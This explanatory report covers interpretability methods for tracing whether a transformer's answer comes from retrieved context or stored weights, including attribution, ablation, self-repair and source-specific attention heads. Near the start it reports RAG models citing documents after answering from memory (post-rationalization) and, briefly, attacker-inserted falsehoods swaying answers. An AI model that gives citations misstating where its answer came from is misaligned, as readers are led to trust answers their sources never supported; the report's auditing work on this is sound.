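# Separating Computation Paths in Transformer Language Models for Explanation and Auditing

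## What a transformer draws on when it answers

A transformer language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To answer a question, a model can draw on the text in its input window, called the context, and on knowledge stored in its weights during training, called parametric memory. Many deployed systems also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds relevant documents and adds them to the context before the model answers.

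Suppose a RAG system is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and retrieves a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", a fact the model also saw many times in training. If it answers "Berlin" and cites the document, the output alone doesn't show whether the model copied the answer from the document or produced it from its weights and then looked for a passage to match. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and calls the second behaviour post-rationalization. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations showed this behaviour.

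Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model with a stricter control. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon and ran the same prompt again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the context. Planted words moved the citation in this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from web pages. These rates are not directly comparable with the 57%, because the models differ and the earlier test counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Neither experiment proves that the weights supplied the answer, but a citation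 that four pasted words can move is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

### From tokens to logits

The model first turns each token into a token embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that training has fixed for that token. The model then keeps one running vector at each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (FFN).

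Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three further vectors from the running vector at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

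where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. It then adds up the values in those proportions and writes the result into the stream at position $i$. In the Berlin case, a head at the end of the prompt whose query matches the key at "Berlin" in the document can carry that word to the place where the answer is due. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the two halves of this operation are separable: queries and keys determine where a head looks, values determine what it carries over.

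An FFN works on each position by itself. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function and the vectors $k_u$ and $v_u$ are fixed weights. Researchers often read this as a memory lookup. Each $k_u$ detects a pattern in the running vector, and the matching $v_u$ is what the FFN adds when the pattern is present; *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the FFN on this reading as a knowledge retrieval module. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention.) A pattern for "capital" together with "Germany" could thus add a push towards "Berlin" with no document in sight.

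After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix $U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since every component only ever adds to the stream, the final vector at the last position is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} a_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} f_\ell$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding of the last token, $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is the output of that layer's FFN. Multiplying by $U$ is linear, so the logits split the same way, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. An analyst can read off how much each head and each FFN added directly to the logit of "Berlin".

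The equation leaves out layer normalization, an operation that rescales the running vector at each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that for a fixed input, this mostly amounts to one common factor that reweights the contributions. The split therefore holds for a single run, but the factor depends on the whole vector, so removing one term also changes the scale of the others.

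The sum separates the answer by component, but reading the attention terms as "context" and the FFN terms as "memory" is only roughly right. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information between positions and FFNs as often transforming features and retrieving facts. Yet even the first term, $x_0U$, which passes through no attention and no FFN, holds stored knowledge. Elhage and colleagues give the example that "Obama" often follows "Barack", an association that the embedding and unembedding matrices can hold between them. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists storage in FFNs as a hypothesis and also locates memory in attention heads. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the FFN neurons they studied without much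 change in the model's predictions. She suspects that attention weights hold part of the knowledge. Redundancy among the neurons could produce the same result, so the finding is evidence against a simple map of where facts are stored but does not establish where they are.

### Four sources

Augenstein distinguishes two kinds of knowledge, parametric and contextual. Designs that try to keep sources separate need a finer division, because text in the context window can come from different places and the contents of some stores never enter the window.

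| Source | Example | Route to the output in use | How to take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent context | The user's question and the last few sentences | Attention over nearby positions | Cut or edit the text |
| Retrieved text in the context | A document that a search tool placed in the window | The same attention heads | Delete or swap the document |
| External memory with its own route | A database, a datastore or a cache of past states | A separate input to a layer, or a separate term at the output | Empty the store or close the route |
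| Parametric memory | A fact learned in training | Embeddings, attention weights and FFNs | No clean switch in an ordinary transformer |

The first two rows differ only in where the text came from. Once a document is in the window, its tokens go through the same heads as the user's own words, and the standard architecture keeps no record of their origin. External memory differs because it enters the model through a route the designer built for it. Usage varies for caches of past keys and values. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies them as parametric memory because they are part of the model's internal state. They are in the third row here because they hold what the model processed at run time and can be emptied without changing any weights.

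Whether a model's stored knowledge competes with the text it looks up depends on the material. *The Library Theorem* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to look up values by opening pages. When the pages held random strings, the model had no stored answer, so a correct response implied a lookup. With encyclopedia text, accuracy collapsed in one of the larger settings, even though the model opened about one page in the typical trial. The paper infers from the pattern of failures that the model generated answers from parametric memory anyway. Even without confirmation of that explanation, a log entry showing that a page was open does not prove that the answer came from it.

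### Who needs to know, and why

A company that deploys the model has to fix a wrong answer differently depending on where it came from. If it came from an outdated document, the company can replace the document. If it came from the weights, a new document may not fix it, and the company would then have to retrain the model or edit its weights, which can change its answers about other facts.

Making models follow the context more closely is not a general fix either. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use the example of a model that has stored Argentina as the football World Cup champions. It should accept a prompt reporting that Spain won the 2026 final, but resist a falsehood that an attacker has inserted into the prompt. By default, models can do nearly the opposite of what a deployer wants. Augenstein reports tests in which manipulated context swayed models more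 easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often, even though people add retrieval for the changing facts.

Users mostly want to know how far to trust a citation. In law or medicine, the cited document may be long and hard to judge, so a reader who cannot easily check whether the passage supports the claim relies on the citation as a sign of how the system reached it. If the answer actually came from the model's weights, the citation gives the reader unwarranted confidence in it. Wallat and colleagues call this misplaced trust, and it can occur even when the answer is right.

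An auditor has to establish where information came from and sometimes that the system no longer holds it. Han and colleagues rate external stores as strongest for supporting provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and parametric memory as weakest for auditability and deletion. Deleting a person's record from a database does not remove the information from the system if the model also learned it in training and can still produce it.

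### Attribution, ablation and faithfulness

Attribution means assigning credit for an output, either to sources such as a document or to components such as an attention head. It is hard to tell when an attribution is right. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), gave the standard requirement that an interpretation should reflect the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers judge faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

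Two proposals make the requirement easier to test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps readers predict the model's answers to slightly altered questions. Wallat and colleagues require that a cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Both proposals suggest the same working definition, that an attribution is faithful if it matches what the model does when someone changes the credited source. If the attribution credits a document for the answer "Berlin", then editing the document to say "Bonn" should change the answer.

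Ablation is the general name for such tests, in which an experimenter removes or replaces an input or a component and measures what changes. Ferrando and colleagues list several ways to do this inside the model. The experimenter can set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over other inputs, or swap in the output from another run. In their example, a model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy", but completes it with "France" after the experimenter swaps in an FFN output from a run on "Paris is in". The choice of replacement matters because a zero can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use, and a drop in performance may then reflect damage more than lost information. An unchanged answer can also mislead, because another source or component may have made up for the missing one.

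### Paths and leakage

A path is a route through the computation by which a source can affect the output. The smallest useful case is a model with one layer. Write $x_0$ for the last token's embedding and $A$ for what attention adds at that position. Then, leaving out normalization,

$$\text{logits} = AU + \mathrm{FFN}(A + x_0)\,U + x_0U$$

A fact in the document can reach the output directly through $AU$. It can also pass through the middle term, because the FFN takes $A$ as part of its input. An auditor who counts $AU$ as context and the middle term as parametric memory will therefore attribute some of the document's influence to memory. This is an example of leakage, which is influence from a source that reaches the output by a route other than its own path. A separated path is one whose contribution the architecture keeps distinct, so that someone can read it or switch it off alone.

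Paths are much harder to track in deeper models. A model with two attention layers, one head in each and no FFNs has four paths from the last layer's output back to the embedding, and each further layer doubles the number. With GPT-3's 96 layers, there would be a 29-digit number of paths, even with a single head per layer.

### Three places to separate

Designs intended to separate computation paths differ in where they put the partition. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) proposes dividing the stream by which component writes to it. Attention adds to one stream and FFNs add to another, so the final vector has two labelled parts. Both kinds of component still read the two streams combined, so content can cross from one stream to the other between layers.

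Another option concerns where knowledge is stored. *MemoryLLM* (2026) trains its FFNs on context-free token embeddings, so their input contains nothing that attention has copied from a document. It separates what goes into the FFNs, whereas Kerce and Fox separate what comes out of each component. Other designs keep facts in a database instead of in the weights.

The remaining choice is where to merge the memory's contribution with the transformer's. If the memory joins the stream early, later layers can use, alter or override what it supplies, and its share of the answer becomes hard to recover. If it joins at the output, there are two complete sets of predictions to combine. *The COUNT* (2026), which pairs a transformer with a table of short word sequences, compares its own method with adding or multiplying the table's predictions into the transformer's at the output. Both kinds of late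 merging did worse in its general-purpose tests. The paper also notes that under late merging the network cannot correct noisy predictions from the table. This reduces accuracy, but it helps an auditor because the network also cannot blend the table's contribution into anything else before the merge.

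## Why the source of an answer is ambiguous in an ordinary transformer

### The four-condition table

Suppose we run a model on one question under four conditions: with neither the context nor its stored memory, with the context alone, with memory alone, and with both. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. In the Berlin case, the document states the answer and the model has also learned it, so either source would be enough and the four scores are 0, 1, 1, 1.

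A multiple-choice question can give the opposite pattern. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies a prompt that asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Outputting the correct letter, B, requires both the prompt, which pairs B with 1945, and the weights, which store the fact that the war ended that year. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the scores are therefore 0, 0, 0, 1.

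The four scores are $v(\varnothing)$, $v(C)$, $v(M)$ and $v(CM)$. We can measure the context's contribution by removing it from the full system, which gives $v(CM)-v(M)$, or by adding it to a system with neither source, which gives $v(C)-v(\varnothing)$. In the Berlin case, removing either source changes nothing, so each gets a credit of 0. Adding either source on its own produces the answer, so each gets a credit of 1, and the credits sum to 2 for an answer worth 1. In the multiple-choice case, removal gives each source full credit and addition gives each none.

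The standard compromise is the Shapley value. Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953, and Lundberg and Lee popularized it in machine learning in 2017, as the survey *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) recounts. It takes the score with a source minus the score without it, and averages this difference over every order in which one could add the sources. For a set $N$ of $n$ sources, the Shapley value of source $i$ is

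$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

With two sources there are only two orders, so the context's share is the average of the two measurements above:

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(C) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(CM) - v(M)\bigr]$$

The shares always add up to $v(CM)-v(\varnothing)$, so nothing counts twice.

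| | Either source suffices (Berlin) | Both sources necessary (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Context alone | 1 | 0 |
| Memory alone | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit by removal, each source | 0 | 1 |
| Credit by addition, each source | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each source | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, even though deleting the document in the Berlin case leaves the answer correct and deleting the options from the multiple-choice question makes it wrong. A fourth quantity, the interaction $v(CM)-v(C)-v(M)+v(\varnothing)$, is −1 in the Berlin case, where the sources duplicate each other, and +1 in the multiple-choice case, where each depends on the other.

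Results over many questions usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly with neither source, 70% with the context alone, 60% with memory alone and 90% with both. Removing the context when both sources are available lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, while adding it when neither is available raises accuracy by 60. The context's Shapley value is the average of the two, 45 points. All three figures are correct, but any one of them alone doesn't show how much the sources overlap.

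### Why the context-alone run is missing

An ordinary transformer supports only two of the four runs. Leaving the document in the prompt gives $v(CM)$, and taking it out gives $v(M)$. For $v(C)$, the experimenter would have to remove the stored fact about Berlin but keep everything the model needs to read the document, including the ability to understand English, match "Germany" in the question to "Germany" in the text, and recognize that the answer should be a city. The same weights hold these skills and the fact, and nobody has a list of which weights do which job. The distinction between knowledge and reading skill may not be sharp either, since an association between "capital" and city names is knowledge that also helps the model read.

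Comparing runs with and without a document only narrows the context's share to a range, because the score $v(C)$ is missing. With $v(\varnothing)$ set to 0, the context's Shapley value is $v(C)/2$ if the model answers correctly both with and without the document, so it lies between 0 and ½. If the model answers correctly only with the document, the value is $(1+v(C))/2$, which lies between ½ and 1.

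Dividing the context more finely doesn't separate its influence from that of the model's weights. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies Shapley values to the individual tokens of a context, giving a token more credit if adding it to subsets of the other tokens raises accuracy. This can show which words in a document mattered most. But only context tokens receive credit, so the scores cannot show what the model would have answered from memory.

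Experimenters can approximate the missing run in three ways. The first is to use invented entities, for example by giving the model a document about a made-up country and asking for its capital. The weights hold no such fact, so a correct answer shows that the model read the text. Applying that result to the Berlin question assumes that the model reads about Germany in the same way, and the tests in *The Library Theorem* give reason to doubt this. In those tests, the model looked up random strings but apparently answered from memory when the pages held encyclopedia text. An invented name may also resemble real ones closely enough to prompt a guess.

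Experimenters can use facts from after a model's training to run tests with real entities and ordinary prose. However, the model often has outdated information about such topics rather than none. In the World Cup example of Fouilhé and colleagues, a model that has stored Argentina as champions reads that Spain won in 2026. Its answer shows whether the context can override a competing fact, not how well the model answers from context alone. The experimenter also has to know when the training data ended, and some later events are easy to guess.

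Editing the model comes closest to the missing run. The experimenter changes the weights until the model no longer produces "Berlin" from memory, then asks the original question with the document in place. This works only if the edit removes that one fact and doesn't affect the model's ability to read the document. The model may also still recall the fact when the question is phrased differently. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (Dinh, Ding et al., 2026) cites studies in which methods for removing information from trained models could not guarantee that it was gone. Even a clean edit produces a different model from the one under audit. Because the three substitutes fail for different reasons, agreement among them would be better evidence than any one result.

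### Why attention is not context and FFNs are not memory

What attention heads add to the answer can come from memory, and what FFNs add can depend on context. Even in a one-layer model, the FFN takes in what attention has copied from the document. In deeper models, attention can also carry information that an earlier FFN added. Suppose the model is given a question about Germany but no document. An FFN in an early layer can add information about Berlin to the running vector at the word "Germany". A later head can then carry that information to the last position, where it raises the logit of "Berlin". The final sum would list this as an attention term, although the fact came from an FFN's weights.

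In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) confirmed that heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, carry FFN output from one position to another. They used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues had previously identified seven heads that read what FFNs in layers 1 to 3 had written at the position of "32". When Chen and colleagues ranked the components feeding each head, excluding layer 0, one of those FFNs ranked in the top three for six of the seven heads. Because the task involved numbers, the result does not show how often heads carry factual answers this way.

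The same mixing limits what we can learn by swapping attention's inputs. Dinh and colleagues took pairs of equal-length prompts that called for different answers, and replaced the value vectors from one prompt with those from the other. Swapping values alone made the model give the other prompt's answer in about 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Swapping keys as well raised the rate to 100%. So values carry the content that decides the answer, but the model computes them from running vectors that earlier FFNs have already changed. A value vector can therefore contain words from the prompt, stored knowledge about those words, or both.

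Attention's own weights can hold associations too. Kamath and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow. They found heads whose attention to "banana" increased when the stated color was yellow and decreased when it was red, and other heads with the opposite pattern. The match between the fruit and its color thus appeared in the product of query and key, which under the shortcut would only determine where a head reads. An earlier FFN may have supplied part of what the heads compared. When another prompt asked in French for the opposite of "petit", a small group of heads connected the ideas of "small" and "large". The prompt did not contain the answer, "grand", so the attention output was more than a copy of the text.

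### What the standard methods measure

**Attention weights** give the proportions in which a head mixes the values from different positions. A large weight on the document does not establish that the model used it, because the values there may add almost nothing. Many models attend heavily to the first token of a text with no apparent need for its information, a pattern known as an attention sink. Chen and colleagues compared dividing credit by attention weight alone with dividing it by what each position contributed. On short factual prompts, the first token ranked as most important in 18% of cases under the first rule and in none under the second. Attention weights also do not show what information a position holds by the time a head reads it, or why the head attended there.

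**Direct logit attribution** measures how much a component adds to a token's logit through its own term in the final sum. For a component with output $c$ and a candidate token $t$, this is roughly

$$\mathrm{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{c \cdot U_t}{\sigma}$$

where $U_t$ is the part of the unembedding matrix for that token and $\sigma$ is the normalization factor from the same run. The result is called the direct effect. It leaves out everything the component does by changing the input of later layers. An early FFN that identifies Germany as a country could be essential to the answer and still have a direct effect near zero.

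Ablating a component measures its total effect, because the change spreads through all later layers. It shows what the model does without the component, which may differ from what the component did when it was present.

**Activation patching** is a form of ablation in which the replacement comes from a run on another prompt. If the second prompt asks about a different country, such as France, patching in one component shows whether it carries the difference between the two countries, but not whether it carries anything the prompts have in common. Path patching narrows the intervention to a single connection between components. Both methods need a suitable second prompt, and for some questions there isn't one. A patch can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason by activating a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use.

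### Compensation and clean-up

Direct logit attribution and ablation can give very different results for the same component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared them in a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation showed a smaller effect than direct logit attribution, even though ablation removes both the layer's direct contribution and the input it provides to later layers.

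When the experimenters removed an attention layer that strongly supported the answer, later layers compensated. Another attention layer increased its support, and some late FFNs that had been lowering the answer's logit now lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues give a simple model of the problem. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a component that normally equals $u$ and $f$ is a later component that responds to it. In the first version, $f$ always equals $-x$, which cancels $x$ and keeps the output at 0. In the second, $f$ is 0 when $x$ is intact and $u$ when $x$ is ablated, so the output stays at $u$. In both versions, ablating $x$ leaves the output unchanged, and the direct effect of $x$ is $u$. Yet $x$ never influenced the output in the first version and supplied the whole answer in the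 second. Telling the two apart requires examining $f$ as well. The second version repeats the Berlin pattern inside the network, since either component could produce the answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Self-repair occurred across several model sizes and families, but it was usually partial and varied widely between tokens. In some cases, the model did better without the head.

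Some of this repair involves no other head or FFN. Normalization divides the final vector by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest, removing it shortens the vector, and dividing by the smaller factor $S'$ enlarges every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda derive the change for a head whose output goes straight to the end:

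$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 is removed, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.31, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. In their experiments, this rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, a figure they regard as indicative. Replacing a head's output with zeros disturbed the scale most, so they suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

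Erasure also occurs in normal operation. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components delete information from the residual stream that later layers no longer need, to free space. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by adding $-0.7x$. Direct logit attribution attributes $x$ to the first component, but setting that component's output to zero changes the logit by only $0.3x$, because the later component then no longer adds $-0.7x$. If the first component had copied "Berlin" from a document, its direct effect would be more than three times the document's influence on the logit.

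Partial compensation is manageable when searching for the components that matter in a task, because the important ones still tend to stand out. It is a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to know whether an answer depended on a document. If the answer stays the same after the auditor disables the attention heads that read the document, the model may not have used the document, or another component may have compensated only because those heads were disabled.

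### Many explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better measurements would converge on a single account of what a network does, using networks small enough to check the candidate explanations exhaustively. The main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An explanation had to state which algorithm the network used and where in the network each step took place.

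They searched in two directions. First, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity. They found 535.8 on average, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. Second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match required that changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding neurons had the same effect on the output. They tried only two algorithms by hand and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

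As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. These are toy networks without attention, and language models learn far more varied tasks, which could rule out some of the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger networks has to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last few layers.

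They also set out the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. This works for many purposes. If two accounts of the Berlin case both predict that the model will say "Bonn" after someone edits the document, a company that wants to correct documents can use either. The reply helps less when an auditor must decide whether a fact is still in the weights, because that question is about the inside of the model. The pragmatic standard also depends on tests that people can carry out, and they cannot run an ordinary transformer with context alone.

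### Tracing credit through a single run

A more specific cause of disagreement is that methods for scoring components, routes and input tokens rest on different assumptions. To address this, Chen and colleagues' method, Unpack, derives all three kinds of score from one forward pass (one ordinary run of the model). It relies on the key-and-value form that attention and FFNs share. Unpack fixes how strongly each key is matched at the level from that run, so the rest of the computation becomes a network of linear connections.

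It then works backward from the logit of the chosen token. Each component at the last position starts with credit equal to its direct effect. The method divides that credit among the component's entries, which are source positions for a head and neurons for an FFN. An entry with match strength $\phi_i$ and value $U_i$ receives

$$I_i = I \cdot \frac{\phi_i\,(U_i \cdot d)}{\sum_k \phi_k\,(U_k \cdot d)}$$

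where $I$ is the component's credit and $d$ is the direction in which it is measured. A lower limit on the denominator prevents the shares from exploding when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Each entry's credit then passes to the earlier components that produced it. For a head, one third goes through the query, one third through the key and one third through the value. The process repeats until all the credit has reached the input tokens.

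The results agree well with established tests. In models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the strength of a component's connections predicted the damage from cutting them, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. Chen and colleagues also deleted input tokens from 300 sentences in order of credit and measured how fast the predicted token lost probability. Unpack's order did about as well as the best existing method's and far better than a random one.

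However, components in layer 0 received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the task under study was present. Chen and colleagues noticed this only by comparing matched prompts with and without the task. They conclude that a component's contribution in a given run differs from its causal effect, and that their method complements interventions but doesn't replace them. In the four-condition table, a single pass corresponds only to the run with both sources. Analyzing that pass can show in detail how the model reached "Berlin" with the document present, but not whether the model would have said "Berlin" without it.

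A more basic obstacle to separating context from memory is that Unpack assigns all credit to input tokens and none to the weights. If the model answers "Berlin" from memory, the credit goes to words in the question such as "capital" and "Germany". If it reads the answer from a document, some credit may go to the same words, because they helped a head find the right sentence. The routes show which FFNs were involved, but not whether an FFN recalled a fact or only processed text from the document. Assigning part of the credit to an FFN's stored vector would not resolve the ambiguity. A neuron's contribution is the product of an activation, which depends on the input, and a vector, which is fixed by training. Removing either one removes the whole contribution, as in the 0, 0, 0, 1 case, so any division of credit between them is a convention.

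### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath and colleagues work on attribution graphs, an earlier Anthropic method that also traces influence backward through a run. The nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that researchers can label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The edges show how strongly one feature influences another. The original method froze the attention patterns to keep the edges linear, so it could show what a head carried but not why the head attended to one position rather than another. For the World War II question, the graph led from the letter B in the prompt straight to the output B, without showing why the model had chosen B over A or C.

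The newer method fills this gap by decomposing the attention score. If the query-side and key-side vectors are each a sum of features, written $f_a$ and $g_b$, the score before the softmax splits into one term for each pair:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a,b} f_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_b$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. The full expression also has terms for biases and for activity that the features don't capture. The method separately calculates how much each head contributes to each edge, so an analyst can see which heads carried the information and why they attended where they did.

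Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts, apparently from memory rather than from the context. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the others. They suspect that the other heads had been compensating.

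On the World War II question, the heads that selected B responded to a "correct answer" feature at the position of "1945". Suppressing this feature there and adding it to another option shifted the model's answer. This explains the answer much better than the original graph did, because it shows that stored knowledge determines which part of the context the model copies. However, the method explains only the scores before the softmax, while the final pattern depends on competition among positions. Researchers also have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts on one model, with no measure of how often such explanations hold.

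In the World War II example, the tracing also stops before it reaches the origin of the fact. The prompt never states when the war ended, so that knowledge must come from the weights. Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" feature back to two sets of features. One set, at the position of "1945", represents that year as the end of the war. The other, at the relevant words of the question, represents the end of the war. They could not follow the connections between positions any further because these passed into error nodes. Error nodes represent the activity that the labelled features fail to reconstruct.

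## Reading the source from an ordinary model's internals

Leaving the architecture alone has practical advantages. A company can keep the model it already runs, without retraining it or risking the loss of accuracy that a new design might bring. An auditor with access to the weights can examine systems already in use. The source of an answer may also be easier to find than the general ambiguity suggests. If some parts of a trained model do most of the reading from documents and others do most of the recall, an auditor can concentrate on those parts.

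Researchers have tried to read the source from an ordinary model's internals by looking for attention heads that specialize in one source, or by comparing the model's running vectors with and without the document.

### Heads that read and heads that recall

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) searched for specialized heads in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first needed prompts whose answers had a known source. For reading, they used NQ-Swap, which has 4,746 questions with Wikipedia passages in which a false answer replaces the true one. In one passage, the singer Carrie Underwood expands the Palace of Versailles, so a model that names her must have taken the name from the passage. For recall, they asked questions without a passage and kept only those the model answered correctly.

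They then measured each head's contribution with AttnLRP, which traces credit backward from the answer's logit, as Unpack does, but under different rules. If $z^h_i$ is the output of head $h$ at position $i$, the head's score for an answer $y$ is the sum of all the positive credit that reaches that output:

$$R^h(y) = \sum_i \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; R(z^h_{i,k} \mid y)\bigr)$$

Here $k$ runs over the numbers in the vector. The next step subtracts a head's average score on recalled answers from its average score on false answers read from a passage:

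$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passage}}\bigl[R^h(y_{\text{false}})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no passage}}\bigl[R^h(y_{\text{true}})\bigr]$$

The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads. Each group makes up roughly 10% to 15% of a model's heads. A head that contributes equally in both settings has a $D_h$ near zero and is in neither group. The method assigns no positive contribution to a head for lowering the logits of wrong answers.

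Ablation supports the division. Removing 20 heads of the relevant type from Llama lowered recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and setting, and removing 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Recall here is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's output. Removing random heads made almost no difference. The heads were identified using only NQ-Swap, but removing them also lowered recall on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions. When asked who expanded Versailles, the intact Llama answered "Louis XIII", a name in the altered passage. Without its in-context heads, it gave the correct answer, "Louis XIV", which does not appear in the passage.

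The two groups are not fully independent. Removing parametric heads barely affected answers read from a passage, and slightly improved them when the passage was false. But removing in-context heads also reduced recall when there was no passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some of these heads read the question, so they divided each head's credit among the words it attended to. Some in-context heads, which they call task heads, drew on the question, while others, called retrieval heads, drew on the answer in the passage. Credit for the question peaked in the middle layers, and credit for the answer peaked later. Gemma 2 also had some task heads on the parametric side, so the ability to interpret a question is not specific to either source.

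To test these roles more directly, they transplanted the heads' activity between prompts about people's biographies:

| Heads in Llama 3.1 | Intervention | Recall of the expected text | Same intervention with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 task heads | Copy their outputs from a question into another person's biography that has no question | 94.8% | 18.0% |
| 50 parametric heads | Copy their outputs from a statement about one person into a question about another | 38.8% | 6.7% |
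| 40 retrieval heads | Increase their attention to a poem title placed in a biography | 93.5% | 15.9% |

The parametric result is by far the weakest. This may be because heads can carry information from an earlier FFN, so a parametric head may pass along a fact without storing it. Kahardipraja and colleagues studied only attention and left its interaction with FFNs as an open question.

### Tracing one answer to its source

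An auditor needs a verdict on a single answer, and averages over thousands of questions do not provide one. For this, Kahardipraja and colleagues built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At the position where the first answer token is due, the probe calculates how strongly each retrieval head pushes towards that token $t$:

$$s_h(t) = \mathrm{LN}\bigl(W_O^h z^h\bigr) \cdot U_t$$

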